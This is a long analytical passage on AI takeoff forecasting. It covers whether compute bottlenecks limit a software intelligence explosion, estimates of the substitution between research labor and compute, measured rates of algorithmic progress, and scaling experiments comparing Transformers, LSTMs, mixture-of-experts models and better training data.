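Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, thought Davidson had given too much weight to the CES model. The compute available for AI experiments had grown by around eight orders of magnitude in the 13 years since AlexNet, the image-recognition network that helped start the deep learning boom. The labor devoted to frontier research had grown by only three or four orders of magnitude, and by less after adjusting for quality and duplicated work. If labor and compute were strong complements, such uneven growth should have made one of them a hard limit on progress and the other nearly useless, but progress did not stop.

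One possible answer is that compute was so scarce in 2012 that extra researchers would have achieved almost nothing. Greenblatt doubted this, because it seemed obvious to him that more labor would still have been useful three or four years before he wrote, when companies had a hundredth of the compute. But if he is right and σ is low, companies must since have built up something like a compute overhang within research.

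If labor and compute start in balance, σ is 0.7, and research compute grows 100-fold with no new hiring, the formula implies that research effort rises only 3.7-fold. But the ceiling rises from 5 to about 500, so unlimited labor could now speed up research by another factor of 135. In effect, there are too few researchers to use most of the new compute. Greenblatt meant this as a reason to doubt that σ is low. But if σ is low, early scaling may have built up a large reserve for AI labor to exploit.

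Greenblatt also argued that if σ were low, companies would spend a shrinking share of their budgets on compute as chips get cheaper, and they don't. The change in the ratio of compute to labor is weaker evidence on its own, because chips have become far cheaper relative to researchers, and companies would respond by shifting towards compute unless the two were perfect complements. Estimating σ requires comparing the size of the shift with the change in relative prices.

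Greenblatt also imagined a company with OpenAI's resources but a staff of aliens who think ten times more slowly, and whose best researcher is only as good as OpenAI's median technical employee. If that company would progress about ten times more slowly, it would be a strange coincidence for the benefits of better researchers to run out at exactly the level of OpenAI's staff. Davidson replied that real researchers constantly ask for more compute, whereas the aliens might have more than they could use. Experiments could therefore limit progress at the human level even if they did not at lower levels. Davidson still accepted that the history was evidence against the simple CES model with a ρ below −0.2, and thought the objection was weaker if the scarce input was large experiments rather than compute.

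### Counting experiments instead of chips

Better algorithms also reduce the compute that each experiment needs. If algorithms become twice as efficient, a company can train twice as many models of a given capability on the same chips. Both inputs then grow with A. Doubling both inputs in a CES function doubles the output whatever σ is, so the ceiling disappears and the condition for an explosion goes back to λ > β. Davidson considered this a serious problem for the compute-bottleneck argument, which depends on an essential input staying fixed.

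Skeptics can reply that researchers working on the next frontier model learn little from cheap copies of an old one. They need near-frontier experiments, whose size is a fixed fraction of the largest current training run. Whitfill and Wu write the number of these as

N = x × research compute / training compute

where x is larger than 1 if researchers can extrapolate from smaller runs. If experiments at a thousandth of frontier scale are informative enough, x is 1,000. A company with equal amounts of research and training compute can then run 1,000 useful experiments. If it increases both tenfold, it can still run only 1,000. Better algorithms do not change the number either, since they raise the effective compute of the experiments and of the frontier run by the same proportion.

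Davidson gave the skeptics two answers. First, OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute, and AI researchers might learn to extrapolate from even smaller runs. x would then grow over time, and the ceiling would rise with it. Second, Davidson thought the skeptics' argument implied that algorithmic progress should already have slowed. The largest training runs had grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute over the previous decade, so the world could run fewer near-frontier experiments, but algorithmic progress had not slowed.

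The second answer is less convincing for individual companies. If a company raises its spending on a model from $1 million to $100 million, it can also raise its experiment budget a hundredfold and keep running the same number of experiments at a thousandth of full scale. Davidson later guessed that the number of such experiments had shrunk slightly or held steady. Because near-frontier experiments have not become vastly more plentiful relative to labor, Greenblatt's historical argument is much weaker against this version of the model.

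Whitfill and Wu estimate that labor and compute are substitutes when they count total research compute, but complements when they count near-frontier experiments. Chan and colleagues, who include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, call the evidence on compute bottlenecks mixed. They say it is unclear whether experiments have to grow in proportion to frontier training runs.

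### What early scaling does to research effort

If total research compute is the input, the ceiling on research effort is proportional to it. A developer that starts takeoff with ten times as much compute has a ceiling ten times as high, which is about 50 times the original research effort if σ is 0.7 and 320 times if ρ is −0.2. The pace of progress rises less than research effort does if researchers duplicate each other's work. If λ is 0.5, ten times the effort gives about three times the pace.

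A ceiling matters only if there is enough labor to approach it, so the table compares the effect of the same extra compute before and after AI labor arrives. It assumes equal weights and a thousandfold increase in labor.

| Elasticity of substitution | Gain in research effort from ten times the compute, with human labor | The same gain, with 1,000 times the labor |
|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.7 | 2.4 times | 8.3 times |
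| σ = 0.83 | 2.8 times | 5.7 times |
| σ = 1 | 3.2 times | 3.2 times |
| σ = 2 | 4.3 times | 1.1 times |

When σ is below 1, additional compute helps moderately before takeoff and a great deal afterwards. The objection to early scaling is strongest in this case. When σ is well above 1, additional compute helps mostly before takeoff, and AI labor later makes it almost irrelevant. A low σ makes a software intelligence explosion on a fixed number of chips less likely, but makes that number more important.

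The result is different if near-frontier experiments are the scarce input. Scaling research and training compute together doesn't change how many of these experiments developers can run, so the ceiling doesn't change either. Early scaling also doesn't speed up research before takeoff, so it leaves a larger software overhang. Developers use up that overhang only a little faster, because they have no additional experiments to run. The small speedup comes mainly from the easier ideas that are still available. A company would lower its own ceiling by putting most of its new chips into larger training runs, and raise it by keeping its largest runs small and spending the compute on research.

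If researchers instead need experiments at a fixed level of capability, the relevant input is effective compute, which early scaling does not change at the start of takeoff. Compared with a developer that scales later, one with ten times the chips but algorithms a tenth as efficient can run the same number of these experiments and about as many AI researchers.

### What the formulas leave out

One critic of the debate objected in 2026 that the CES function is static. It describes how this month's labor and compute combine into this month's research, but not how the resulting ideas make next month's inputs more productive. A ceiling of 5 or 32 therefore does not show whether progress accelerates over time. Economists can address this by placing the CES function inside the Jones law, as Whitfill and Wu do. But in their version with total compute, better algorithms increase only the supply of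 AI labor. If better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, the ceiling rises as ideas accumulate, and the figures in the first table apply only to the moment when the AI researchers arrive.

The equations also treat the feedback as instantaneous. Ord points out that AI researchers need time to develop and deploy a better system, and that growth cannot reach infinity in a finite time unless each cycle becomes rapidly shorter. Large training runs can take months. More chips let a company run more experiments in parallel, but they don't necessarily make a sequence of experiments much shorter when each one depends on the result of the last. This limits how much early scaling can speed up research, even where compute is scarce.

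Both formulas also leave out the possibility that larger computers make new improvements available. Forethought notes that researchers may have been finding easy improvements at each new scale of hardware. If so, ideas would get harder to find at a faster rate once hardware stopped growing. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability equals training compute T times the smaller of A and T. If T is 100, raising A from 10 to 100 makes the system ten times as capable, but raising A further has no effect until the developer has more compute. With T at 1,000, raising A would keep helping until A reached 1,000. But Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that researchers may have concentrated on methods that suit large computers because they expected computers to keep growing. If hardware stopped growing, researchers might look for other kinds of improvement.

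## Statistical estimates from AI companies' data

The elasticity of substitution between compute and labor, σ, determines whether extra compute speeds up research mainly before takeoff or mainly afterwards. Until 2025, people usually quoted a value of 0.7, estimated from data on American factories. Whitfill and Wu then made the first estimate from AI companies' data.

### Wages, chip prices and σ

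Their method measures how far companies shifted towards compute as it became cheaper relative to researchers' pay. In the CES model, the relationship is

ln(research compute / staff) = σ × ln(wage / price of compute) + constant

so σ is the slope of a line through the data.

The data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. There are 27 observations, each for one company in one year, and 11 of them are from DeepMind. The regression allows for lasting differences in productivity between companies, so its estimates rely on how each company changed over time.

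Much of Whitfill and Wu's data consists of rough estimates. They took headcounts from PitchBook, a business database that doesn't separate researchers from other staff. They calculated wages from financial statements where these existed and otherwise used sources such as job postings and salary websites. For the price of compute, they used the rental price of the chips each company was probably using. They took training compute from Epoch AI's list of notable models. They had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute at every company, a ratio taken from a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024.

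The estimate of σ based on total research compute was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, or 0.66 after allowing for errors in the data. At that value, a tenfold fall in the price of compute relative to wages goes with a 380-fold rise in compute per employee. The estimate based on the number of near-frontier experiments was −0.10. σ can't be negative in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

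Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis in several ways. For the last row of the table, they replaced each company's own pay with local pay for skilled workers, in case something else, such as better research methods, had raised both the company's pay and its use of compute.

| Sample or method | σ with total compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
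| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local pay instead of company pay | 2.77 | 0.13 |

They describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout, which is true of the right-hand column but not quite of the middle one. Changing how they calculated compute prices lowered σ to 0.89, which would make compute and labor weak complements. The estimate for 2020 onwards has a standard error of about 0.67, so it doesn't rule out complements either. The evidence that labor can replace compute is therefore weaker than the main estimate suggests.

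### Why the same data give opposite answers

Suppose, for example, that over several years compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, while a company's largest training run grows 1,000-fold and its staff grows 2.6-fold. If research compute is always a third of training compute, it also grows 1,000-fold, so research compute per employee rises about 380-fold. Such a strong response to the lower price suggests that compute and labor are substitutes.

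A near-frontier experiment now needs 1,000 times as much compute, at a tenth of the price per unit, so it costs 100 times as much relative to wages. The company still runs as many of these experiments as before, because research and training compute have grown by the same factor. Experiments per employee have fallen only 2.6-fold in response to the hundredfold price rise, which implies an elasticity of substitution (σ) of about 0.2. The company seems to be paying for expensive experiments because it can't replace them with people.

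But the company's unchanged number of experiments is inferred from the assumed ratio, not observed. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that their second estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio has changed a lot. If research compute in the example had grown 100-fold instead of 1,000-fold, σ for near-frontier experiments would be about 0.7.

The assumption also puts training compute on both sides of the second regression, because it is an explanatory variable and the outcome is a third of training compute divided by staff. Once training compute cancels out, only headcount is left, so the estimate of −0.10 mostly shows that headcount had little to do with the relative price of compute in years with similar training compute. In an earlier version of the work, Whitfill and Wu leaned towards the second result because adding training compute shouldn't have changed σ if the first model was right, but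 this is a weak test when training compute is part of the outcome.

The 1:3 ratio of research to training compute is also doubtful. Epoch AI estimates that final training runs used only a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. If the rest counts as research, the ratio is closer to 9:1. Cunningham and colleagues say that estimates for Chinese companies are similar. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*, the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI use much more compute on experiments than on final runs.

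Part of the gap probably comes from different definitions of "training". One reader of the earlier version calculated that the $3 billion OpenAI reportedly spent on training in 2024 would have paid for about 50 models the size of GPT-4, so much of that money may have gone to experiments. A wrong ratio would bias σ only if it changed over time, but when estimates for a single recent year differ this much, there is little reason to trust that the ratio has been constant since 2014.

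Cunningham and colleagues, including both Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive. The uncertainty matters for early scaling because if the first result is right, extra chips would mainly help before takeoff, whereas if the second is right, they would leave a larger software overhang.

### Returns to research when compute counts

In a 2025 essay, Anson Ho of Epoch AI and Whitfill estimated r, the returns to research effort, in a different way. They first used the number of published papers to measure research effort in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, and got central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9. Chan and colleagues calculate that with r in that range, AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation, if nothing else slowed it.

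Ho and Whitfill did not think much of paper counts. Language models, for instance, use a type of connection between layers that owes a lot to work in computer vision, and a count of language papers misses that work. They therefore made a second estimate from OpenAI's growth between 2022 and 2025. If software progress is steady, r is the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research effort, which is a weighted average for compute and staff:

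r = software growth / (weight on compute × compute growth + weight on labor × staff growth)

One estimate uses continuous annual growth rates of 1.1 for software (threefold a year), 1.3 for compute (3.7-fold) and 0.85 for staff (2.3-fold). It gives compute a weight of about two-thirds because that was roughly its share of research spending. The weighted average growth rate of compute and staff is therefore about 1.15, and dividing software growth by this gives 1.1/1.15, or just under 1.

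This r applies when compute and labor grow together. If only labor grows and σ is 1, r must be multiplied by the weight on labor, here one-third. The range of 1.2 to 1.9 then becomes 0.4 to 0.6, and the OpenAI estimate becomes about 0.3, so progress would slow down instead of accelerating.

Based on the same figures, if compute grew twice as fast while staff grew as before, software progress would eventually speed up by about 76%, because compute contributes 0.87 of the 1.15 growth in research effort. This is close to the 70% response in the earlier worked example. In that example, a 76% response would leave an extra software overhang of about 0.4 OOM.

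However, spending shares may be a poor guide to the weights. A reader of Whitfill and Wu's work guessed that doubling Anthropic's researchers would multiply its research output by 1.5, and doubling its chips by only 1.18. These guesses imply a weight on compute of about 0.29. The reader pointed out that a company minimizing its costs would then spend more on researchers than on compute, but Anthropic spends more on compute. Whitfill agreed that the cost model might be wrong, since hiring very quickly is expensive and large buyers of chips may get discounts.

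With a weight of 0.29, the response of software to faster compute growth falls to about 38%, and the extra overhang in the worked example rises to about 1.1 OOM. Whether AI labor alone could sustain an acceleration also depends on the weight and on the rate of software progress. The table gives r multiplied by the weight on labor, using OpenAI's growth rates for compute and staff.

| Weight on compute | Software improves 3 times a year | Software improves 10 times a year |
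|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 0.29 | 0.8 | 1.7 |

Only the last value is above 1, but it combines one person's guess about Anthropic with growth figures for OpenAI. The calculation also omits outside research, which OpenAI's staff draw on. Ho and Whitfill think academic effort has probably grown more slowly than effort in companies, so including it would raise r.

Because the data are so poor, Ho and Whitfill argued that researchers should run experiments. They suggested randomly assigning researchers different compute budgets and comparing how much each group improves the software. This would measure the missing quantity fairly directly, although researchers with small budgets would have to avoid using the others' findings. Ho and Whitfill also proposed testing whether methods that work in small training runs still work in large ones, and measuring how much progress comes from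 better data. Only a few organizations could run the largest tests, since a test at frontier scale takes as much compute as training a frontier model.

### How fast software improves

The threefold rate in Ho and Whitfill's calculation comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024). They collected more than 200 results from language models tested on two standard bodies of text between 2012 and 2023. The compute needed to reach a given score halved about every eight months, with a 90% interval from two to 22 months. That is close to a threefold reduction a year, but the interval runs from 1.5-fold to 64-fold.

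More recent estimates are mostly higher. In 2026, Ho compared them for Epoch AI and made a best guess of tenfold a year. The comparison includes two estimates from 2025, one by Aaron Scher and one by Ho with a different group of colleagues, as well as one from Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's work on compute slowdowns.

| Estimate | Central figure (times a year) | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3 | 1.5 to 64 (90%) |
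| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | 3 | 2 to 40 (95%) |
| Ho and others, 2025 | 6 | 2 to 50 (95%) |
| Scher, 2025 | 20 | 2 to 200 (80%) |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 10 | 2 to 50 (80%) |

Other recent work gives similarly wide ranges. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites published estimates ranging from threefold to 60-fold a year, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* takes its range of twofold to sixfold from a 2024 study.

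Researchers get these figures in two ways. The simpler method is to pick a level of capability, find the AI models that reached it with less and less compute, and measure how fast the requirement fell. With only a few models at each level, this can give absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the training compute. If that fivefold monthly improvement continued for a year, software would improve 5^12-fold, or more than 200 million times. The other method is to fit a statistical model of how capability depends on compute and time, but the estimate then depends on whether the statistical model is right.

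Ho and colleagues' model treats software quality as a function of the date alone, so it assumes all companies have equally good software at any given time. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, showed how this can bias the estimate of software progress. If companies with better algorithms also train on more data, the regression attributes some of the algorithms' effect to data and understates software progress. If they train on less data, the regression underestimates the effect of data and overstates software progress. In Whitfill's simulations with a moderate correlation between data and algorithm quality, estimates ranged from 16.5% to 93% a year when the true rate was 45%.

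Whitfill had some evidence that Ho and colleagues had overstated the rate of progress. In experiments that kept algorithms fixed, the exponent describing how much additional data helps was about 0.37, whereas Ho and colleagues estimated about 0.04. Their model divides the yearly improvement by this exponent to get the rate of progress, so an exponent nine times too small makes the rate nine times too high. Applied to the continuous growth rate, this correction would reduce the estimate from a threefold increase each year to an increase of about 13%.

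Whitfill called this a first-pass argument because the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues attributed the difference to the size of the models in their data. Ho has nevertheless described the criticism as potentially devastating. However, a comparison of individual models suggests that the true rate is well above 13%. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does much better on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Ho used this and other GPT models to calculate a rate of twofold to fivefold a year. That estimate relies on a single benchmark, and developers may have trained the later models to do well on it.

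Measured software progress can also be rapid even if researchers find few new algorithms. Ho thinks that better data accounts for much of the progress. In distillation, for example, developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early case, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with about 3% of its training compute. Estimates usually leave out the compute that trained the larger model, so they count gains that earlier hardware spending made possible as software progress. Scaling can also contribute directly. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues found that some methods save more compute in larger training runs.

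### What a trend over time cannot show

Even a precise estimate of the past rate of software progress would not show how much of it depended on compute. Ho and Whitfill used growth rates for OpenAI of threefold a year for software, 3.7-fold for compute and 2.3-fold for staff. Software might improve by about 0.85% for every 1% increase in research compute, by 1.3% for every 1% increase in staff, or threefold every year regardless of either. All three theories fit the past equally well. But if compute stopped growing while staff kept growing, software progress would fade under the first theory and continue at threefold a year under the other two.

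Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a summary of the 2024 study, lists as one of the study's limitations that algorithms improved while compute was also growing. The same problem came up in an online discussion of earlier Epoch AI research on image recognition. One participant concluded that a permanent halt to larger training runs would at most roughly double the time until advanced AI, because algorithms would keep improving. Another replied that historical trends can't show what would happen if compute stopped growing, because compute causes algorithmic progress. This participant argued that researchers find good ideas by using compute to run many experiments, most of which fail. The first participant agreed that experiments need compute but thought most were small, so a halt to large runs would leave them largely unaffected.

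The image-recognition data could not settle this. One of the researchers explained that almost all the models had used a typical amount of compute for their year, and that separating the effects would require models that had used far more or far less than usual. The researchers' statistical model assumed that better algorithms could replace compute.

This is a serious gap because the extra software overhang in the worked example depended much more on how software responds to compute than on how fast software improves, while most of the statistical work has focused on the rate of improvement.

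Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research. A few years of such figures could replace Whitfill and Wu's constant ratio of one-third. Whitfill suggests separating cause from trend by assigning compute or algorithms at random, or by finding an outside event that changed companies' compute but not the quality of their algorithms. A delayed delivery of chips to one company but not its rivals might be such an event, if the company shared what happened to its research.

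## Scaling experiments: which improvements need large compute to appear

Outsiders can't randomly assign chips inside an AI company, but they can train old and new methods side by side at several sizes and see how the difference changes with compute. These experiments help test the objection's claim that larger computers make new improvements available. They may also explain why measured software progress looks fast even though the methods have changed little. Epoch AI points out that GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 have fairly similar designs, although they came out almost six years apart. If software progress were tenfold a year, compute efficiency would have improved a million-fold between them.

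### Compute-equivalent gain as a function of compute

Researchers compare training methods by their compute-equivalent gain. If reaching a given performance takes 300 units of compute with an old method and 100 with a new one, the new method has a gain of 3. Most earlier work treated the gain as a single number, but Gundlach and colleagues define it as a function of compute, f(C). A model trained with the old method on C units performs as well as one trained with the new method on C/f(C) units.

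An improvement is scale-independent if f is constant, so one small experiment is enough to measure it. If f rises with compute, the improvement is scale-dependent, and a small experiment understates its value in a large training run.

Performance in these studies usually means loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. As compute grows, loss falls towards a floor set by the unpredictability of the text itself:

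loss = floor + A × C^(−α)

On logarithmic axes, the part above the floor is a straight line with slope −α. A better method that changes only A shifts the line sideways, which gives the same gain at every scale. A method that raises α makes the line steeper, so the gain grows with scale.

### What Gundlach and colleagues measured

Ho and colleagues' statistical estimate implies that language models became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find the sources of this gain, Gundlach and colleagues built a small modern Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, with 3.6 million parameters (adjustable numbers). They swapped in older components one at a time and retrained it.

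Most components mattered little. A newer activation function gave a gain of 1.17, a better way of encoding word positions gave 1.44, and newer learning-rate schedules gave less than 1.05. Moving the normalization step earlier in each layer gave 1.87.

The combined gain was also smaller than the product of the separate gains. Gundlach and colleagues compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM, the leading kind of language model before the Transformer appeared in 2017. The product of the separate gains was 21.7, but the measured gain was 7.9. For the changes made since 2017, the product was 3.55 and the measured gain was 1.33. An old component probably does worse in a modern system than it did in its own time, because the other parts were not designed to work with it.

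Small, separate improvements therefore could not account for a factor of 22,000. Gundlach and colleagues next trained Transformers and LSTMs at a range of sizes, up to about 29 million and 20 million parameters respectively. The LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformers to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extrapolating these trends to the amount of compute in use in 2017 gives a gap of about 77 times.

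The fitted α is 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute therefore multiplies the gap by about 2.4. A Transformer with 2017-style components has an α of 0.089, so its line is almost parallel to the modern one. The gain from later refinements therefore grows by only about 10% with each tenfold increase in compute.

The other strongly scale-dependent change was in how developers divide compute between a larger model and more training data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended putting most additional compute into larger models. In 2022, DeepMind's researchers found that model size and data should grow about equally, and demonstrated this with a model called Chinchilla. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from this correction instead of measuring it. Their formula gives almost no gain at 10^19 floating-point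 operations (FLOP), where the two recommendations nearly coincide, but a gain of about 3.4 at 10^22 and about 7 at 10^23. They put the gain at 3.7 for the compute in use in 2023.

Together, the changes come to a factor of about 3,360 by 2023. Measured in orders of magnitude, 88% of this comes from the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction. The other 12% is a factor of only about 2.7, and most of that is assumed. Gundlach and colleagues took a gain of 2 for mixture-of-experts models from earlier studies and found the remaining factor of 1.33 in their own experiments.

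### Extrapolation and the choice of baseline

The total of 3,360 is much less certain than the measured gaps. Gundlach and colleagues ran their final experiments in three days on eight V100 chips, which were already several years old. Epoch AI objects that they extended trends from small runs across about five orders of magnitude, and that how much the improvements depend on scale may itself change with scale.

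Small errors in slope change the total greatly over that distance. If the difference between the two slopes were 25% smaller or larger, with performance at 10^16 FLOP held at its measured value, the total would range from 485 to 35,860. An earlier version of the paper gave a total of 6,930, as did the abstract that Gundlach and colleagues presented at the ICML machine learning conference in 2026. The two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the progress in every variation they tried.

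The comparison may also have been unfair to the LSTM, because researchers have spent years working out how to scale Transformers and have done little comparable work on LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues tuned the learning rate at each size and tested a two-layer version, which did worse, but they acknowledge that better settings could narrow the gap or change its slope. As a precedent, they cite stochastic gradient descent, an older training procedure that researchers long thought was much worse for Transformers, until a study nearly closed the gap with the right settings.

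Scale dependence also makes the measured rate of software progress depend on the baseline. Suppose developers adopt the Transformer, make no further improvements and increase training compute 4.2-fold a year, the historical rate that Gundlach and colleagues use. The efficiency of their methods would appear to grow about 1.7-fold a year relative to an LSTM, but not at all relative to the Transformer they already have. A statistical study that compares models over many years can therefore record rapid software progress in a period when developers only increased training compute.

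The forum post *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) uses this to explain away much of Ho and colleagues' estimate. Its author, who claims no expertise in training language models, guesses that improvements to the core training method, apart from the Transformer itself, have produced at most about a tenfold gain since 2018, or roughly 30% a year. That is not far from what the small experiments found.

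### Mixture-of-experts models

Gundlach and colleagues assumed a twofold gain for mixture-of-experts models, which is probably too low for recent designs. An ordinary, "dense" Transformer uses every parameter to process every word. A mixture-of-experts model contains many small sub-networks and sends each word, or piece of a word, through only a few of them, so it can have far more parameters without needing much more computation per word.

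Earlier researchers had found that the advantage of mixture-of-experts models shrank as models got larger. In *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024) attributed this result to training models of every size on the same amount of data, because mixture-of-experts models need more data before their advantage shows. They ran more than 100 experiments, varying the amount of data and the size of the experts. Their fitted formula gives a gain of about 20-fold at 10^20 FLOP and more than 40-fold above 10^25 FLOP.

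Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, also found that the gain increases with compute, but their estimates are lower. After training more than 300 models, they predicted a gain of just over 7 at 10^22 FLOP for one mixture-of-experts design. To test this, they trained a model of that design, which uses only 0.85 billion of its 17.5 billion parameters for each token (a word or piece of a word), and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters. Trained on the same trillion tokens, the mixture-of-experts model did slightly better with less than a seventh of the compute. This is stronger evidence than an extrapolation from tiny models, but it confirms the size of the gain at only one scale, not how fast it grows.

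If Gundlach and colleagues had used 7 instead of 2, their total would have been nearly 12,000. They note that the better designs mostly fall outside the period they studied.

The gain from mixture-of-experts models grows slowly with scale. A rise from 20 to 40 over five orders of magnitude of compute is about 15% for each tenfold increase, while the gain from switching from LSTMs to Transformers grows by a factor of 2.4 for each tenfold increase. The theory in *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) distinguishes cases where additional experts mainly change the constant in the scaling law from cases where they change its exponent, which makes the gain depend on scale. An improvement that already gives a large gain at 10^20 FLOP is worth finding even without a frontier computer.

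### Needing compute to pay off and needing compute to be found

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) divided improvements into compute-independent ones, which help about equally at every scale, and compute-dependent ones, which help mainly in large runs. From published results, they estimated gains of 20 to 50 for the Transformer and 7 to 11 for mixture-of-experts models, and classed both as compute-dependent. The compute-independent improvements they examined had gains below 2.

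They also ran their own experiments on models with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. The table gives the compute-equivalent gains. They expected the improvements in the first three rows to be compute-independent and those in the last two to do better at scale. The last two are variants of attention, the part of a Transformer that relates words to one another.

| Change | Gain in the 50-million model | Gain in the 110-million model |
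|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both, with FlashAttention (a faster implementation of attention) | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |

Sanderson and colleagues took this as support for their classification, but it is weak support. By the reported gains, both attention variants improved with size but neither became better than the baseline. Yet both ended with a lower loss than the baseline in the larger model, which by the paper's own definition means a gain of at least 1, so the figures are inconsistent. The combined gain from the supposedly compute-independent changes also fell by about half when the model roughly doubled in size. The two model sizes are too close together to show what happens over several orders of magnitude.

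Henry Josephson, one of the paper's co-authors, concluded more boldly in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025) that the largest advances needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate, which would make a software intelligence explosion harder to achieve. A commenter on the forum version replied that this was false because researchers had first developed the three largest advances at tiny scale.

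The history of the Transformer supports the commenter. By Sanderson and colleagues' own figures, the smaller of the two original Transformers took 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP to train and beat a translation system that had taken more than 20 times as much. A single modern AI chip could do that much computation in a few hours. The Transformer's advantage grew enormously with scale, but it was already obvious in this small model. Sanderson and colleagues also say that researchers may first identify compute-dependent improvements in small experiments.

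Josephson has a better argument, which is that small experiments may now be large enough to reveal which methods improve with scale. An experiment on a few hundred of Nvidia's H100 chips is small next to a frontier training run but enormous by the standards of a few years ago. Companies with a lot of compute can therefore explore more effectively without repeatedly training frontier models. On this view, early scaling helps researchers find scale-dependent improvements before takeoff, provided that companies give them some of the new chips.

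### Better data as a rival explanation

Besides scaling, better training data could also explain rapid software progress without many new algorithms. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that most of this progress comes from better data. Developers have moved from largely unfiltered web pages to carefully chosen and often synthetic text that closely matches the tasks they test their models on. Millidge's main example is that Qwen3, a Chinese model from 2025, performs far better than Meta's Llama 2 from 2023, although their architectures and training setups are nearly identical.

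Millidge acknowledged that the argument rested more on experience than detailed evidence. Qwen3 was also trained on more data. The essay proposed testing the argument directly by training models with old and new methods on old and new data, with compute held fixed.

Patel and Han ran a version of this test in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). They combined publicly known training recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years, and trained models with up to 10^19 FLOP. Loss isn't comparable across different texts, so they compared the models by their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At the largest size, better data gave a gain of 12 and better recipes gave a gain of 3.7.

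As in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, the gains did not multiply. Patel and Han found that upgrading data and recipes together gave an improvement of 1.57 times a year, or about 15-fold over six years. Multiplying the separate gains of 12-fold and 3.7-fold would have given 44-fold. They describe the effects of data and recipes as mostly independent, but they base this on test scores, which are not proportional to compute.

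Patel and Han's results are compatible with those of Gundlach and colleagues. Patel and Han start with GPT-2, which was already a Transformer, so their comparison leaves out the switch to the Transformer, the largest scale-dependent change. Gundlach and colleagues measured loss on a fixed text dataset, so they could not measure gains from better data. Their total is about a sixth of Ho and colleagues' estimate, and they suggest that better data, better ways of dividing text into pieces and many small innovations could account for the rest. Both studies find modest gains from post-2017 architecture changes, at least in small models.

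Data may matter less at the frontier. Patel and Han suggest that small models benefit more from carefully chosen text because they have little capacity to waste, while a large model can learn from almost anything useful. Forethought cites a study in which filtering data helped at small scale but became counterproductive with enough compute. That would be the opposite kind of scale dependence, in which more compute makes an existing improvement less valuable. Patel and Han also think some changes to model recipes would show larger gains at scale, and that much model research served mainly to make very large training runs possible.

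Epoch AI thinks both explanations are partly right. Capabilities improved during 2025 without much growth in training compute, and better data explains this more easily than scale-dependent algorithms do. But data may not account for everything, because some studies found very rapid progress even after trying to exclude models trained on synthetic data or on the outputs of larger models.

The difference matters for takeoff because, if progress comes mainly from data, automated researchers might find improvements without ever-larger training runs. Patel and Han report a comment by Greenblatt that many past improvements in data look like ones automated researchers could find just by testing different data and keeping what works. But most of the newer datasets that Patel and Han tested were better selections from the same web pages, and developers can gain only a limited amount from better selection.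 The experiment didn't cover synthetic data or material written by experts, which could raise that limit.

### How slow progress was with compute held fixed

A software intelligence explosion takes place on a fixed stock of chips, so it matters how fast methods improved at a fixed scale. Forethought compared the two rates using figures from the first version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper. Between 2017 and 2025, measured efficiency rose 21,400-fold as compute grew, which implies a doubling about every seven months, but only 155-fold at a constant 10^18 FLOP, which implies a doubling about every 13 months. The difference would probably be somewhat smaller with the later figures, since the extrapolated total for 2023 has fallen by half.

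Even the slower rate depends almost entirely on the switch from LSTMs to Transformers. Excluding that switch leaves a factor of 2.7 over the six years to 2023 in Gundlach and colleagues' estimate, or one doubling about every four years, although this omits improvements in data. Patel and Han's combined rate, which includes data and starts after the switch, is 1.57 times a year, or one doubling about every 18 months. They measured this rate directly at fixed training compute, but only for small models and public methods.

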